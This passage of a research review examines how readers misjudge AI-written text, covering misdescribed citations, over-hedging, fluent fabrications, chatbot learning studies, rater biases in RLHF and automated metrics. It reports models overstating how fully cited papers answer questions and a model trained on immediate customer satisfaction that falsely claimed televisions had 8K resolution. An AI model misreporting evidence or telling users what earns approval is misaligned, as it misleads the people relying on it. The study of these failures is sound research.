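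In 43 cases, an answer described a cited paper as covering all or nearly all of the question. Checking the papers showed that 34 of these descriptions were wrong, because the paper differed from the question in several important ways. For example, GPT-6 Sol was asked about predicting which personal information someone will share, and it replied that the question had been studied "substantially". The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. Someone who hadn't read that paper would have no reason to doubt the answer.

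The share of wrong descriptions is high partly because Zyskind took the questions from papers that reviewers had accepted as new. Few earlier papers can have come close to answering those questions, so most claims of a near match were bound to be wrong.

Recent models can also understate claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from published papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the original claims and weakened or narrowed another 38%, compared with 0.4% and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported qualifications.

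Many of GPT-6 Astra's retractions were justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and agreed that 18 changes, taken from rewrites meant to answer a reviewer's likely concerns, counted as retractions. Both judged 13 of them warranted and one unnecessary. But in one paragraph the model cast doubt on the claim that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, even though the paper's own data confirmed it. A reader could follow that paragraph easily and conclude that the evidence was weaker than it was.

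Four other PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's polished paragraphs and its more defensive versions. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both, but rated the defensive versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and their authors less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). The sample was very small, and the versions differed in more than how much they hedged. Still, a basic comprehension test would not have shown that the two versions gave these readers different ideas of how sure the authors were.

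The models in these two studies weren't asked to write summaries, so the results don't give a current figure to compare with Peters and Chin-Yee's 26% to 73%. But they show that recent models still make claims stronger or weaker, depending on the task.

### Rating a text beside its source

If readers always noticed missing content when they had the source in front of them, their judgments of faithfulness could be a good substitute for checking each claim.

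In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 306 people, almost all native English speakers. Participants believed they were trying out an AI system that translated English into Chinese and back. They saw the original beside the final English version and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

In fact, the researchers had prepared every text in advance. ChatGPT-4 paraphrased each source to make it easy to read, and a researcher then made a second version that restored content the paraphrase had lost. The sources were simple stories or passages from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words.

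| Source | Readable version | Source-retaining version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 |

The complexity of the source affected the ratings. Readers rated the source-retaining version of the simple stories clearly higher than the readable version, but showed no detectable preference between the two versions of the *Meditations*. The difference between these results was statistically significant (p = .034). Yet the readable version of the *Meditations* had again lost much more of the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the source's main words was 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the source-retaining version.

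Readers of the *Meditations* may not have noticed the missing content, or they may have noticed it and decided that clearer sentences made up for it, since a single rating of overall quality combines clarity and completeness. The 95% interval for their preference ran from −0.38 to 0.41 points, so they could have modestly preferred either version.

The design adds further doubt because there were only two texts of each kind, and the stories differed from the *Meditations* in genre and age as well as difficulty. Mao and colleagues also tested the readable and source-retaining versions in separate periods rather than randomly assigning people to a version.

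Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the faithfulness ratings in the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues. Readers in that study compared each summary with a scientific abstract, which for most laypeople is probably closer in difficulty to Marcus Aurelius than to a children's story.

### Fluent fabrications

Readers without a source can only judge whether a text sounds true. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing and rate how factual each was, from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and others were polished fabrications written by the researchers, including one that described a Chinese dynasty that never existed. When the summaries had no label, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43).

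The 95% interval for the true text's advantage in perceived factuality, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −1.7 to 0.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with readers judging the true text slightly more factual or the false text considerably more factual, so the result doesn't prove that they judged the two equally factual.

The comparison also mixed truth with topic. In the unlabelled condition, the only true text was about quantum computing, while both fabrications were about silk or matcha. In another condition, where the texts carried a "Made with AI" label, this was reversed:

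| | Silk and matcha | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 (false) | 5.78 (true) |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 (true) | 5.04 (false) |

Quantum computing got the lower rating both times, perhaps because the subject is less familiar. Within each topic, the true version rated slightly higher, by 0.42 and 0.74 points. If the label affected every text equally, the true versions had an average advantage of about 0.6 points, but this is a rough estimate because different people read the versions. The experiment shows that fluent but made-up text can get a fairly favourable rating. It does not show that readers cannot detect such text at all.

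### Reasoning texts and how a model produced them

Readers can also be wrong about how a model produced a text. Many LLMs write out step-by-step reasoning before answering, and people often read this as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which steps depended on which others.

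To test whether a sentence in the model's reasoning depended on an earlier one, researchers deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If the new sentence meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted one. The researchers then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions, each with four earlier sentences to choose from. Deleting only one of the four changed the later sentence's meaning. As a hint, the researchers showed the beginning of the new sentence.

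People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. People who expected to do well scored no higher than the others.

The texts were easy solutions to school arithmetic problems. In one, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint.

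Accuracy was 37.8% on texts written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts written by Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that sentences with an obvious logical connection drew people away from the right answer.

Part of the difficulty comes from defining dependence by the effect of deleting a sentence. A deletion can have no effect even when the model normally uses the sentence's content. For example, the problem also states the length of a sprint, so the model could lose one mention and still use the other. Readers failed to predict the effect of deletions, which is a narrower question than how the model solved the problem. But they could follow every line of the arithmetic and still be wrong about what led the model to write it, so how clear a text seems is poor evidence about the process behind it.

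### Checking against the source

Comparing the text with its source catches many errors. When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions and, in another set of questions, kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A separate check seems to work better than Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies while writing, although the models and tasks were different.

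People can also check summaries for errors. In the Cochrane trial, they corrected numerical errors in the AI-assisted summaries before any reader saw them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a test in which five models each wrote an abstract of an unpublished paper. The researchers who had written the paper then compared each claim with the text and listed the mistakes. Lay readers can seldom do this, so whoever publishes the summary has to check it.

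Publishers could show readers the results of checking a text's claims. In a third condition of the fabrication experiment, a panel beside each text showed how many of its claims had support. Ratings rose to 8.08 for true texts and fell to 3.93 for a false one. But the researchers had set every panel by hand to be correct. Their automatic scoring program was barely better than chance at identifying false answers, and readers would presumably trust a wrong panel too.

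Checking a summary against its source also won't catch overstatement in the source itself. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A summary could match such an abstract and still overstate the finding. Models may not correct for this. According to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, an evaluation of 22 LLMs found them more susceptible than people to spin, which is reporting that makes a trial's results look better than they are.

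Checking each statement in a summary can miss what the summary leaves out. A reader who checks "The spray reduces sneezing in adults with hay fever" against the trial would find that sneezing did fall, and might approve the sentence. To catch the omission, the reader would have to list what a patient needs to know from the trial, then look for each point in the summary. In the German study of discharge letters, researchers used such a list to catch GPT-4's omissions.

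## What readers prefer compared with what they later remember, decide or do

Most experiments on generated text test people within minutes of reading, but people often need the information later. Some researchers have therefore measured what readers still knew days later, what they decided or whether they gave money. Several also asked readers what they had preferred.

Many of these studies gave people a chatbot instead of a finished text, which changes what people do as well as what they read. Someone with a chatbot may take fewer notes, ask about related subjects or skip parts of the original. They may then remember less even if the chatbot's sentences were clear, so these results are evidence about study habits. To learn about the quality of generated text, researchers have to give people finished texts from different writers and keep the task the same.

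### Chatbots and note-taking in English schools

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England. Each pupil studied two history passages of nearly 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone studied one passage with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For the other passage, one group only took notes, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took a test they had not been told about.

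The analysis covers 344 pupils, mainly because some missed the second session. The scores were:

| Test (maximum score) | Chatbot | Notes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 |

| Test (maximum score) | Chatbot | Chatbot and notes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts (20) | 8.95 | 9.68 | 0.13 |
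| Comprehension (12) | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 |

The effect size is the average difference between a pupil's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Pupils scored significantly higher with notes alone than with the chatbot on all three tests. Adding notes to the chatbot raised scores much less, and the two significant results were only just below the usual .05 threshold (p = .040 and .048).

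Forty-two percent of pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking, 27% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or weren't sure, although the paper's abstract states that most preferred the chatbot. On five-point scales, pupils rated the chatbot 0.68 points more enjoyable than note-taking. They also rated it 0.41 points more helpful for understanding and learning the text (95% interval 0.22 to 0.59), even though they knew less after using it than after taking notes.

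The pupils found the chatbot more helpful, but when the researchers asked them how well they had done the task, the average answer was the same for both methods. Preferences also agreed with the test results in the other group, where 51% preferred using the chatbot with notes and 16% preferred the chatbot alone.

To take notes, pupils must pick out the main ideas and put them into words, which is tiring but probably helps them remember. The university students in Deslauriers et al.'s active-learning class similarly learned more but felt they had learned less. Some pupils avoided the work of note-taking when they could both take notes and use the chatbot. For about a quarter of them, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

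The experiment had no group that only read the passage, so it can't show whether the chatbot harmed learning or just helped less than notes did. Pupils often asked the chatbot for information beyond the passage, such as Nelson Mandela's life story, but the test gave no credit for learning it. Since everyone read the same passages, which the researchers had adapted from textbooks, the results compare ways of studying and don't show that GPT-3.5's explanations were worse than a person's would have been.

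### A college experiment in which AI helped

An American experiment found a lasting benefit from AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use any generative AI tool, and the rest could use only traditional resources such as websites. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and a ten-question test about a week later.

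| Test | Average without AI access | Gain from AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 56.3% | 6.7 points |
| A week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

Both gains were statistically significant and equal to 0.27 standard deviations. Students with AI access also enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points on an 11-point scale, and 88% of those who used AI called it somewhat or very helpful. These favourable impressions matched the results, although the 88% excludes the roughly one third of students with access to ChatGPT who never sent it a prompt and may have expected little from it.

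Students with AI access learned more than the others but did not rate their own knowledge significantly higher. On the 11-point scale, their ratings were only 0.02 points higher right after the learning session, and the difference a week later was 0.18 points. These ratings alone would not have shown the benefit, much as the ratings in the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues did not show the advantage of human-written summaries.

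Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a third of the gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the later gain, since the second test had new questions.

After the second test, students estimated how much AI had changed their score, or would have if they had used it. Those who had been free to use it estimated an average gain of 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. Those who had worked without it expected a gain of 25.2 points. People may judge a tool's benefit much better after using it, though large errors by individual students could have cancelled out in the average.

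How students used AI also seems to have mattered. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, while about a third had it do the work for them, such as drafting their essays. In the first session, the essays of students who had AI do the work were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, they were only 0.02 better. Students who asked for explanations had an advantage of 0.05 at first and 0.22 later, but neither difference was significant. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in motivation or ability from the start.

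The school and college results are compatible because they compared AI with different alternatives. In the schools, the alternative was a study method that already works well. At the college, students without AI worked as they normally would. The college students were also older and had a newer model, GPT-4o. But even the college experiment can't isolate the effect of the generated text's quality, since students with AI access also spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

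The results of other experiments vary in the same way. Contractor and Reyes collected estimates from 13 randomised experiments on learning with AI and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. In one of them, high-school students with GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work than those who used traditional study methods, but did worse on a test.

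People can also misjudge how AI affects their work. Contractor and Reyes cite Becker et al. (2025), who found that AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, though the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

### Generated study guides and overconfidence

Giving everyone the same generated material removes some of these differences in how people use a chatbot. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), 273 undergraduates read six passages and then spent another five minutes on each. One group reread the passages, a second had a ChatGPT-generated outline beside each passage, and a third had the same outline with 20 blanks to fill in from lists of options.

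The three groups did not differ credibly on the test's detail or inference questions. Students enjoyed both kinds of outline more than rereading, and enjoyed the plain outline most. The groups nevertheless gave similar ratings of how much their method had helped them understand, remember and answer questions. Students' enjoyment did not reflect how much they learned, but their judgements of helpfulness were roughly accurate, unlike those of the English pupils.

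Students also predicted their test scores twice, once after the first reading and once after studying. Their average overconfidence was:

| Method | After reading | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Plain outline | 8 points | 15 points |
| Outline with blanks | 6 points | 6 points |

Both columns use the same test score, so the increases come from students raising their predictions. Rereading the original passage raised predictions about as much as reviewing a generated outline, which suggests that the extra confidence came from passively reviewing familiar material rather than from anything special about ChatGPT's writing. Filling in blanks probably kept predictions down by showing students what they didn't know. It also improved scores on the questions that matched the blanks.

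No group had an outline written by a person, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT's outlines were better or worse than a person's. The groups also took the test at the end of the experiment, and a difference between them could have appeared days later.

### Generated answers and web links

A chatbot's answer also saves people from finding and combining sources themselves. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested the effect in seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants learned about a topic from an LLM or through a web search and then wrote advice about it for a friend.

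The LLM users felt they had learned less than the people who searched the web, according to Melumad in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. They also put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people, who didn't know where the advice came from, found the LLM users' advice less helpful and trustworthy and were less willing to follow it. The LLM users' sense that they had learned less therefore matched the lower quality of their advice.

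Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that the researchers judged the depth of people's knowledge using their own reports, human judges and programs that analyse text. None of these measures tests comprehension. Someone who knows a lot about a topic may still write short, generic advice if they don't care much about the task. The LLM users put in less effort, so their advice may understate what they knew.

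In some of the experiments, both groups received the same facts, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. But one group got a finished answer, while the other had to put one together. A summary written by a person would have saved readers the same work. The results are evidence against learning from ready-made answers, whoever writes them, but provide little evidence on whether LLMs write them worse than people do.

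### Remembering generated and human text

Johal (2026), in *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension*, came closer to testing the text itself. In this undergraduate project at the University of California, Riverside, business students received a ChatGPT summary, a human-written summary or an AI-generated audio explanation of the same topic, then took one quiz immediately and another about four hours later.

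The groups' immediate scores did not differ significantly, as in the Cochrane trial, but their scores then changed by significantly different amounts, favouring ChatGPT's text over the human one. Average scores rose slightly between the quizzes, but some of the later questions were easier, so the rise doesn't mean that people remembered more over time.

Everyone took the same two quizzes, so easier questions alone can't explain why the groups changed differently. But the second quiz may have covered points that ChatGPT's summary happened to explain better. Giving half the students the quizzes in the opposite order would have helped rule this out.

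Confidence and scores were positively related in all three groups. In an exploratory analysis, the relationship at the later quiz seemed strongest among readers of the human summary. This is consistent with the idea that readers find it harder to judge how much they remember of generated text, but one small project with a four-hour delay is weak evidence. The school and college experiments had longer delays but did not compare finished texts, so these studies don't establish whether people remember generated writing better or worse after several days.

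### Preferences and medical decisions

Hospital research found a clear conflict between preferences and decisions long before LLMs. Monitors in neonatal intensive care show a baby's heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen and other measurements as graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether written descriptions would help staff more than graphs. The researchers showed 40 doctors and nurses medical scenarios, half as graphs and half as text written by two experts, and asked them to choose suitable actions from a list of 18.

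In this test, hospital staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they viewed graphs, and they were no slower. Yet most of them said they preferred the graphs, perhaps because they were used to them and because graphs let experienced staff look for patterns themselves.

The experts took a long time to write their descriptions, so a follow-up study tested whether a computer could write them instead. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008), 35 staff judged 24 new scenarios, a third of them in each format. A person's score for each scenario was the share of the appropriate actions they chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones they chose. For example, choosing one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35.

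| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 |
| Text by experts | 0.39 |
| Text by a computer | 0.34 |

The experts' text led to significantly better decisions than the computer's text or the graphs, which did not differ significantly from each other. Its advantage over the graphs was modest, at 0.06. If every scenario had two appropriate actions, that would mean choosing one more appropriate action in about every eight scenarios.

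Both kinds of text described the same data, so this experiment does provide evidence about text quality. The experts' descriptions were longer, grouped related measurements together and had a more coherent narrative. The researchers did not formally measure preferences, but several participants said the computer's descriptions sometimes seemed awkward or inconsistent.

However, the comparison was not entirely fair, because the three clinicians who wrote the human text also decided which actions counted as appropriate. Although they tried only to describe the data, they may have emphasised the details that had led them to those actions. The program was also far simpler than an LLM, so its score can't show how well staff would do with text from a current model.

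For LLMs, the closest parallel is *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, which found that most users sometimes preferred the less helpful plan. In the hospital, people preferred a familiar format to one they performed better with. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the preferences between plans, because all the plans were generated text.

### Seeming persuasive and changing what people do

The text that more readers call persuasive may not be the one that persuades more of them. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of people donate to a charity without seeing an appeal. Of those who read appeal A, 70% call it persuasive and 12% donate. Of those who read appeal B, 50% call it persuasive and 15% donate. Appeal A therefore raises the donation rate by only 2 percentage points, while B raises it by 5. Such a reversal could easily happen, because people who already support a charity will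 probably find its appeals convincing, even though many of them would have donated anyway.

Researchers can measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after an appeal, or by comparing people who saw it with people who did not. People's actions are usually better evidence than what they say they would do. In Melumad and Yun's research, for instance, readers said they were less willing to follow advice from LLM users, but stated willingness is only an impression.

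In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers published experiments that measured real donations. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg's own summary, describes AI competing against elite debaters and professional canvassers, who could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was about three times as effective as the professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. Because the outcome was money, it didn't depend on whether people found the AI persuasive or realised it had influenced them. But a donation doesn't show that the donor understood the charity's work, or that everything the AI told them was true.

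The result also comes from conversations rather than finished texts. According to Hackenburg, the AI did better because it filled its messages with factual information and delivered it faster than any person could. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage disappeared. This suggests that the advantage came from giving people more information, not from writing more persuasive sentences.

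Static messages would be a better test of generated writing, but only if they are compared with good human writing. An LLM message that is as persuasive as an amateur's may still be less persuasive than a professional's. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) note that earlier studies had found LLMs as persuasive as people on political issues, but had used human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing websites, whose writing can be poor. Their own study compared LLM messages with ones by professional political consultants.

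## Choosing and training models by impressions, automated scores or reader learning

Readers' impressions also affect how models write, because developers train models on people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose texts that only seem clear, training will produce more such texts. Developers can instead rely on scores from a program, or test what readers learned.

### From a choice to a reward

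The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people choosing which of two answers to the same request they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the writing model to produce answers that get high scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores to the choices:

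P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either answer. The probability of choosing one over the other depends only on the difference between the scores.

Take the two invented summaries of the hay fever trial. The qualified one explains that the spray did not help people with mild hay fever, and the unqualified one leaves this out. Suppose that 70% of raters choose the unqualified summary because it is shorter and sounds more positive:

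| | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by raters | 70% | 30% |
| Score from the reward model | 0.85 | 0 |
| Readers who know whether the spray helps mild hay fever | 25% | 90% |

A difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or 70%, so the reward model has predicted the raters' choices perfectly. The formula does not use the last row.

Training can also exaggerate raters' preference for the unqualified style. If training penalizes drift from the model's original behavior with strength β, it should multiply the odds of that style by e^(0.85/β), which is about 70 when β is 0.2. A model that began by using each style half the time would then leave out the qualification about 99% of the time, although 30% of raters had wanted it.

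The result of this training depends on what raters reward when they compare answers. If most had chosen the qualified summary, the same process would have trained the model to write more carefully.

### What sways raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early warning in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had one group rate the overall quality of models' answers and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

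The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound more assertive or more cautious, and checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Compared with these checks, the paid raters missed more errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks were not entirely neutral. Still, the result suggests that confident wording can hide mistakes from the people whose choices train a model.

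Length has a similar influence. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same request, one standard deviation of extra length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, the strongest association among the 12 features they measured. Relevance to the request added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusal language took away 2.1.

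People also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right, since half of the answers had 57 words or fewer and a longer one had room for more information. Chen and colleagues did not check the facts, so we can't tell from their data whether people reasonably preferred more information or just preferred length. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour length in either case.

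People's preferences also depend on who they are and where they are choosing. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find features that distinguished the answers people chose in seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, those with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often, even when the answers were of equal length. Reddit users preferred answers stated without qualification by 8 points, and they liked jokes and informal language, which raters in two other datasets disliked.

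These are associations, so formatting may partly be a proxy for something else, such as better organisation. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn to produce a feature whether or not it caused people's choices.

### When the reward model and the raters disagree

A reward model can also learn preferences that people don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues had an LLM rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, they compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

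On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who supplied the data chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and a reward model could learn to favor jargon more consistently than they did.

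This would be a particular problem for plain language summaries, because a developer could collect lay readers' choices and still reward jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by retraining the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. This helps only with features that somebody has already identified as a problem.

A model that predicted people's preferences perfectly could still be poor at predicting what helps them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, 126 people used AI-written plans to answer maths and trivia questions. For each question, the researchers compared the plan that most people preferred with the one that led to faster and more accurate answers. The two matched 52% of the time for maths and 56% for trivia, where guessing would give 50%. Six reward models picked the more helpful plan between 51% and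 60% of the time.

People tried each plan only about seven times on average, so the researchers sometimes labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, and no judge could have reached 100%. Still, people did no better with the plan they had personally chosen than with the one they had rejected. They tended to choose shorter plans, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for chatbot answers. For maths, none of the features the researchers measured predicted which plan would help.

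### Rating before or after the outcome

The people comparing plans had to predict which one would help them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from such predictions. They trained small Llama models to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger Llama model played the customers, choosing what to buy and rating the advice.

The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

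When the customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase before collecting the ratings. With this change, satisfaction and value rose together, and people in a separate study also did better with the resulting model.

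Since simulated customers supplied the training feedback, the experiment doesn't show how quickly real customers' ratings would lead a model astray. It does suggest a way to train models that write summaries. Raters could answer questions about both summaries before choosing between them, which would show them some of what they had missed. But they still wouldn't notice omissions the questions didn't cover.

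### What automated metrics compute

Automated metrics avoid the cost of asking people, and most of those used for summaries compare the generated text with a reference, such as a summary written by an expert. Guo and colleagues tested whether ten metrics predicted comprehension in the 2025 study. They used the same kind of regression as for readers' ratings, so a coefficient of 0.04 again means about 4 percentage points. Asterisks mark the results that the paper labels significant:

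| Metric | What it computes | Strict subset | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval | Whether a program can answer questions about the reference by using the generated text | 0.039* | 0.040* |
| Chain coherence | How probable each sentence is, given the topic and the sentences before it | 0.032 | 0.034* |
| Bag coherence | How probable each sentence is, given only the topic | 0.033 | 0.024* |
| BERTScore | How close the two texts are in meaning, according to a language model | 0.011 | 0.028* |
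| ROUGE | How much of the reference's wording appears in the generated text | −0.001 | 0.017* |
| METEOR | How many words the texts share, counting synonyms and other forms of a word | −0.010 | 0.016* |
| BLEU | How much of the generated text's wording appears in the reference | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| LENS | How much people would probably like the simplification | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| GPT perplexity | How badly the model GPT-2 predicts each next word | 0.014 | 0.001 |
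| SARI | How well the words added, kept and deleted match those in a reference | −0.016 | −0.003 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to the words in a text. If GPT-2 gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means the wording is predictable, which may be why researchers use it as a sign of fluency. But a false sentence can be just as predictable as a true one.

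Only QAEval was significant in the strict subset, while five metrics had p-values below .05 in the full set. The paper also marks METEOR as significant in the full set, although its printed p-value is .057. The ROUGE result is also doubtful, because its printed p-value of .002 doesn't fit its confidence interval, which implies a value of about .03 even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

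These results don't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that automated metrics "fail to reflect human judgment". The coefficients for the two coherence metrics were about as large in the strict subset as in the full set. They fell just short of significance in the subset (p = .053), perhaps only because it was a third of the size. QAEval also predicted comprehension about as well as readers' own ratings did.

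That link is still weak and has the same limitation as the link for ratings, because the models had no term for the version of the summary. QAEval may have done best simply because it resembles the comprehension test. If a summary leaves out an answer, both the program and the reader will get the question wrong, even if the rest of the summary is clear.

### Google's prompt-refinement loop

Developers can use a program's score for a text to improve the writing automatically. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded a model for matching a target reading level, as estimated by another program. A model trained only on such a score could reach the right level by leaving out the difficult parts.

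In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Google's researchers added a second score to prevent this. They changed the prompt instead of retraining the model. In each round, one Gemini model simplified 123 short texts, averaging 62 words. Another Gemini model rated each result's readability from 1 to 10, using a prompt the researchers had adjusted to match people's judgements of 129 pairs of texts.

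A third model split the original into separate claims and looked for each one in the simplified text. It also listed any claims that had appeared from nowhere. Errors counted for different amounts: 4 for a false addition, 2 for a claim that was missing entirely, and 1 for a claim that had become less specific. The prompt's score was

score = average readability − average error total / 10

Another Gemini model then revised the prompt, and the cycle repeated until the score stopped improving. A person picked the final prompt from the best ones.

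The division by 10 makes the penalty for errors small. A missing claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite that was one point more readable could omit five claims from a 62-word text and still get the same score. The final prompt can't generally have removed that much, because readers of the simplified texts answered more questions correctly in the trial, and the researchers had written those questions from the original texts.

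The loop is evidence that a developer can optimise how readable a text looks, which is close to an impression, and still improve understanding, at least when another score penalises lost content. But the trial can't show how much the loop contributed, because no group read texts produced by a simple request for plain language or by a prompt refined for readability alone.

### KnowledgeGain: scoring texts by what readers learn

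In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to train a model to write science news that teaches people more. Neither QAEval nor Google's loop involves reader learning.

Their method starts with an LLM writing six questions from a paper's abstract. Two are true or false, two are easy multiple-choice questions, and two require an inference. Each has an "I do not know" option that scores nothing. People answer all six before reading an article about the paper and again afterwards, without being able to look back. The researchers calculate two measures:

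gain = score after − score before

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Normalised gain is the share of what readers didn't already know that they went on to learn. A reader whose score rises from 40% to 85% gains 45 of a possible 60 points, which is a normalised gain of 0.75.

As a first check, 30 science and engineering students read about 30 topics in news articles, abstracts or social media posts. The average gain was about 59 points from the news articles, 54 from the abstracts and 27 from the posts. The difference between news articles and abstracts was not significant. The abstracts had an advantage because the questions came from them.

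Testing thousands of articles on people would cost too much, so the researchers built simulated readers from the model GPT-4o-mini. When asked the questions directly, the model got 92% right, while the students averaged 35% across all their tests, so the researchers gave it five reading habits based on the students' answers, such as guessing confidently or often choosing "I do not know". The model also had to write down a short, imperfect memory of the article and answer from that alone. It then gave a probability for each option, and the program drew one answer at random according to those probabilities.

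The simulated readers then got 39% right, close to the students' 35%. But predicting which texts teach the most is harder than matching an average, and the simulated gains on individual topics matched the human gains only weakly.

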